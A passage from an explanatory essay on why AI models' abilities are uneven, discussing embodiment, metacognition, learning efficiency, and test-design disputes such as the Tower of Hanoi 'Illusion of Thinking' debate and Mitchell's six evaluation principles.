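The first claim also risks becoming impossible to refute if any network that generalises well counts as symbolic after the fact. In 1998, Marcus proposed a stricter standard, that a network's internal steps as well as its answers must match those of a symbolic procedure. Researchers could test Astra's notes in a similar way by changing the hub's recorded position and checking whether Astra's next moves change to match. If they don't, the notes may describe the game without affecting how Astra plays.

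### Bodies, drives and action

In her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that people learn by intervening in the world, out of curiosity and because they care what happens. A language model has no body and no desires of its own, and it learns by predicting text. She quotes a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell grants that text contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. But she concludes from the strange errors language models make that their internal models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours.

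If neural networks mainly lacked bodies, their failures should be most common in physical and social matters. The car wash question fits, since anyone who has washed a car knows the car has to be there. But when Wu and colleagues tested models on similar impossible tasks, the models often failed to use a relevant fact that they could supply when asked about it separately. Many other failures, such as those with rare ciphers and sums in base 9, have no obvious connection to having a body.

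If Mitchell is right, systems that act should also be less brittle than systems that only read. The A3C network learned Breakout by acting and receiving rewards, yet it did badly when the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels. Controllers for simulated robot arms failed when the arm started in a new position. These are weak tests of Mitchell's view, because neither system had anything like a child's years of varied exploration. The game network was trained on only one simple game, and the robot controllers mostly imitated recorded movements.

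LeCun and Browning's claim is now hard to test on leading models, because these also learn from images and practise using software, so their successes can't show what language alone would have achieved. Astra explored unfamiliar games effectively without a body, so actively engaging with a small world doesn't seem to require one, although the test supplied the reason to explore. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports on a working group led by Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who says that curiosity-driven activities such as art and science are particularly hard to reduce to solving tasks. The agents that gave up their most ambitious research aims within a day might have lacked curiosity, but poor judgement would explain their behaviour equally well.

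### Noticing a mistake and acting on it

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson et al., 2025) argues that AI systems are especially weak at metacognition, the monitoring and managing of one's own thinking. People use rules of thumb for problems they can't fully analyse, and choose between them by, for example, recognising the limits of their knowledge or considering another point of view. Johnson and colleagues propose that better metacognition would make AI more robust in new situations. If this is right, models should often fail by using a familiar method where it doesn't apply, without showing any doubt.

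That describes several failures well. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% shortly before losing a large group of stones. Language models given altered riddles mostly explained a trick that the changes had removed.

In other cases, models identified the problem but carried on. GLM-5.1 often mentioned what made a task impossible and then planned it anyway, and Fable 5 kept repeating training runs that it had identified as misleading. These models could monitor their work to some extent, but they were weak at changing their behaviour in response to the problems they found.

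When models judged their own examples of a concept, reasoning models contradicted themselves far less often than GPT-4o did. This suggests that training in reasoning can teach neural networks at least some self-checking, so the lack of it is not a fixed limit.

### Abilities that nobody has measured

*Cognitive dark matter* (Mineault and colleagues, 2026) concerns mental abilities that neither tests nor training data capture well. If models lack such abilities, their scores could keep rising while the gaps go unnoticed. For example, people may not be able to write down how they can tell that a conversation is going badly, so models would have little text to learn from and benchmark designers would have no obvious question to include.

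This version is hard to test, because once someone builds a test for an ability, that ability is no longer unmeasured. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing it, since it measured how well models explore without instructions, which earlier benchmarks had largely ignored. The best score with the standard harness rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months. Models may therefore acquire some of the missing abilities quickly once developers can measure them. But a game with fixed rules and a definite goal may have captured only the easiest part of exploration.

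### Learning from less

A ten-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's training text had over 2,000 times as many words as the child has heard, and Llama 3's had over 100,000 times as many.

Infants can also pick up a simple pattern quickly. Marcus and others played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", in which the last word repeats the first. The babies then heard sentences made of new words. They looked longer towards the sound when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe", than when it stayed the same, as in "wo fe wo". They had applied the pattern to words not in the training sentences, which the network with the roses and tulips failed to do.

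Comparing children and language models by word count is unfair in both directions. A language model learns many languages, several programming languages and far more facts than any child. A child, on the other hand, sees and touches things, gets replies when it tries to speak, and inherits a brain shaped by evolution. But the human genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a model's training text. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so a copy holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The text used to train Llama 3 would take up tens of thousands of times as much space. A child must therefore inherit mostly a way of learning and some initial structure, in other words a strong inductive bias. Marcus thinks this bias includes machinery for variables, but we can't tell from the size of the genome what it consists of.

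Once trained, a model can learn some new things quickly. Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than the median person on most ARC-AGI-3 levels. Training a network from scratch is much less efficient. The small network trained on ConceptARC rules needed about two dozen demonstrations per task to do well. If a new rule resembles nothing in a model's earlier training, the model may need many more examples than a person would. This would explain why gaps in the training text harm models so much more than gaps in experience harm people.

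## Are the tests and the comparison with people at fault?

The fifth explanation for uneven ability is that many tests don't compare people and models fairly. A badly designed test can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. Critics may also be comparing models with an idealised picture of people, who fail at adjacent problems too. But a bad test can just as easily overstate a model's ability, so better tests could widen the apparent gap between people and models as well as narrow it.

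### How a test can hide an ability

In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models, including quite small ones, could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better English and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often showed a better grasp of grammar in their probabilities than in their answers. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf explain that the question also requires models to judge a sentence explicitly, which is a separate skill from tracking its grammar.

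Lack of practice can have a similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching a verb to a distant subject, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

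A test may also allow a model too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental network that can repeat an internal calculation any number of times before it answers. One question described someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the network chose "jars", and after more it chose the correct answer, "glow sticks". A test that allowed only a few repetitions would have missed this ability.

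Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. The small networks that eventually learned modular addition already contained the general method while memorised sums were still causing wrong answers.

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always means the model lacks the ability. They note that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom scrutinize its failures as closely. These cases justify that complaint, but they don't help someone who has to rely on a model's answers without seeing its probabilities.

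The two philosophers also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to dismiss a model's method just because people don't use it. They think a method should be judged by how general it is. Gemini's odd rule in the ConceptARC study still falls short of this standard because it failed on a new grid.

### How a test can fake an ability

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

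The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for the small changes of expression that people made when he reached the right number of taps. Pfungst couldn't suppress these signals even when he tried.

Mitchell describes a modern counterpart in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, so researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams. It could still answer them because their wording was associated with the right answers. Without this check, the score would have looked like evidence that the system could read diagrams.

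Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of the multiple-choice answers affected their performance. A single score from such a test could overstate or understate what a model knows.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about test design began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.

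To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives

M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Beyond a certain difficulty they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

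Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he credits to the model Claude Opus. One objection was that long solutions don't fit into the permitted answer. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, and with a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model has room for 12 discs but not 13:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
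| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Lawsen acknowledged that the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs. He suggested that models stop early by choice, and cited one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But in the Apple experiments, models typically made their first wrong move with eight discs at around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move.

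Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the general procedure, but not that they could have discovered it, since the program is a standard textbook example.

His most damaging objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but the researchers had given the models such versions and marked them wrong for not solving them.

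Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a revised version of the paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They argued that their main findings still held because most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had little trouble with River Crossing when the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but is simple, because one pair can ferry the others across in turn. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

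In one Tower of Hanoi test, Gemini had to give only a few moves at a time, and each new request started from the position reached so far. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so the length of a single answer wasn't the whole problem.

### Many small errors or a failure of reasoning?

A long calculation can collapse even if the model uses the right method throughout. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up in a transformer's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier symbol influences the next one. The model outputs a wrong symbol once the accumulated error passes a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, with two directions in which an error can go, the accuracy on a task of c steps is

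1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r is a noise rate. If r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. On a graph, this looks like the sudden loss of an ability, but nothing about the method has changed.

They tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the discs' labels to rule out memorised solutions and told the models how to find the disc for each move. Accuracy still collapsed, and the accuracy curve fitted their formula. Shojaee and colleagues had found that making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next word didn't prevent the collapse. That is compatible with this account, in which the errors arise inside the network before it chooses a word.

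A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow a fixed procedure. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would support the idea that models learn many local rules.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reduced the errors by voting. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, with only the information needed for that move, and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct move wins with probability

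1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 99% and no voting, a model has a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves. With k = 4, it has about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs. In practice, the system completed them without an error. The researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, so the result shows that models can carry out a long procedure reliably with the right harness, but it doesn't show that they can organise one.

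The replies don't refute the finding that models, at least those released by 2025, start to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when given an explicit procedure. They do undermine the results on impossible puzzles and the claim that a mistake in a long answer shows a lack of general reasoning. The original study also didn't compare the models with people, many of whom would probably make a mistake while writing out 255 moves without discs or a diagram.

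### People miss adjacent problems too

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thought of it unaided.

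Other participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. About 30% of them then solved the tumour problem without a hint. When the researchers suggested that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. Many people therefore knew everything they needed but didn't apply it. Models given impossible tasks often failed in much the same way.

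People also struggle when the logic stays the same but the subject changes. In Peter Wason's card task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must choose the cards that could reveal a violation. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right.

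Griggs and Cox (1982) changed the rule to say that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of the four cards showed either a person's drink or a person's age. Nearly three-quarters of the participants correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cheng and Holyoak (1985) argued that people reason with rules for familiar kinds of situation, such as permissions, rather than with general logic. If they are right, people, like neural networks, rely on rules that apply only in some situations.

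Language models show similar effects. *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and language models on the card task and on arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it tempting to accept. Both people and models reasoned better when the logical answer agreed with everyday knowledge.

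Writing out their reasoning can also hurt the performance of both people and language models. Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* describes unpublished work by Tania Lombrozo and others, who adapted six tasks from psychology for language models. Step-by-step reasoning made the models do worse on three of them, including one on recognising faces.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to grammar tests in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from a network but excuse people's mistakes as slips. The remedy is to test people as well. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose giving a broad sample of adults the same questions, instructions, answer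 format and tools as the AI system.

However, the same conditions may not be equally hard for people and models. ConceptARC puzzles are easier for models when presented as rows of digits, and presumably easier for people when presented as pictures. Firestone recommended in 2020 that researchers adapt the task to each where necessary, so that both face comparable demands. But researchers then have to judge what counts as comparable, and critics can dispute their choice.

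Human failures weaken the claim that people's skill at one problem reliably predicts their skill at similar ones, but they don't show that people and models are equally uneven. Gick and Holyoak's problems shared a structure but looked completely different, whereas models have failed after a change of a few words. People sometimes fail this way too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. But when researchers tested people and models on altered riddles and on simple letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets, the changes affected people much less than they affected most of the models. An idealised picture of people can't explain those differences, because the researchers measured what people actually did.

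### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

If every skill were separate, a model's score on one benchmark would reveal little about its score on another. In fact, models that do well on one tend to do well on many. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for a model's expected score is

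1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a = 1, a model with C = 2 scores 73% on a benchmark with D = 1 and 27% on one with D = 3. A model with C = 3 scores 88% and 50%. One number per model thus gives predictions for every benchmark, including those the model hasn't taken.

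This is good evidence that progress is partly general, and it counts against the claim that benchmark scores predict nothing about performance on other tasks. But it is about differences between models, not about why a single model can master one task and fail at a neighbouring one.

Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a set of questions, and get the same scores on altered versions. Across the models, the score on the original questions perfectly predicts the score on the altered ones. But suppose also that getting a question right makes a model no more likely to get its altered version right. The 70% model would then get the original right and the altered version wrong for 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the questions, and the 90% model for 9%. Such failures become rarer as scores approach 100%, even if the model never learns to treat the two versions as one problem.

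Test scores can share a common factor without depending on a common skill. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer models usually have more training and better methods, and often more weights, all of which can improve many separate skills at once. Benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with checkable answers, so the scale may be a poor measure of open-ended work.

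Predicting individual results probably requires more than one number. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes an attempt that rates the demands of each question on several scales and compares them with a profile of the system's abilities. If such predictions hold for altered versions of familiar questions, a model's failures will be less puzzling, even if its abilities remain uneven.

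### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell accepts that tests can mislead in both directions. Her reply is to test models as psychologists test infants and animals, who can't explain what they understand either. Mitchell sets out six principles in *Six Principles for Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in AI Models* (AI Magazine, 2026), and her post on the subject gives examples:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. What looks like a smile on a monkey can be a sign of terror. Similarly, a model that writes fluently may not have the abilities a fluent person would have, so an exam designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model.
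2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments. Pfungst did this by hiding the questioner's face, and others did it by removing the diagrams.
3. Vary the test items, to find out whether a skill survives changes that shouldn't matter. The scrambled alphabets served this purpose.
4. Investigate how the system gets its answers. Many young children can recite numbers before they know that the words stand for quantities, and only further questions reveal the difference.
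5. Separate performance from competence. Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Later researchers argued that the babies know this but can't yet remember the object for long enough or coordinate the search.
6. Analyse failures and publish negative results. Her example is the study that traced some of GPT-4's mistakes to unlikely answers.

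The fifth principle allows that a failure may come from the test, which is the main point made by defenders of AI. The second and third principles apply the same caution to successes. Mitchell complains that AI researchers mostly report benchmark accuracy and seldom look for other ways a system could have produced the right answers.

Her example of how to do better is a long debate about infants. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill, with one puppet helping it up and another pushing it down. The babies mostly reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured what the climber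 was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi went through several of the same stages in about a year. Critics found that some of the puzzles were impossible, the researchers withdrew them, and others varied the instructions, the harness and the length of the answers. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI, partly because conferences reward novelty and partly because people dismiss negative results on the grounds that models improve so fast. Individual scores do go out of date, but researchers can rerun a well-controlled test on each new model.
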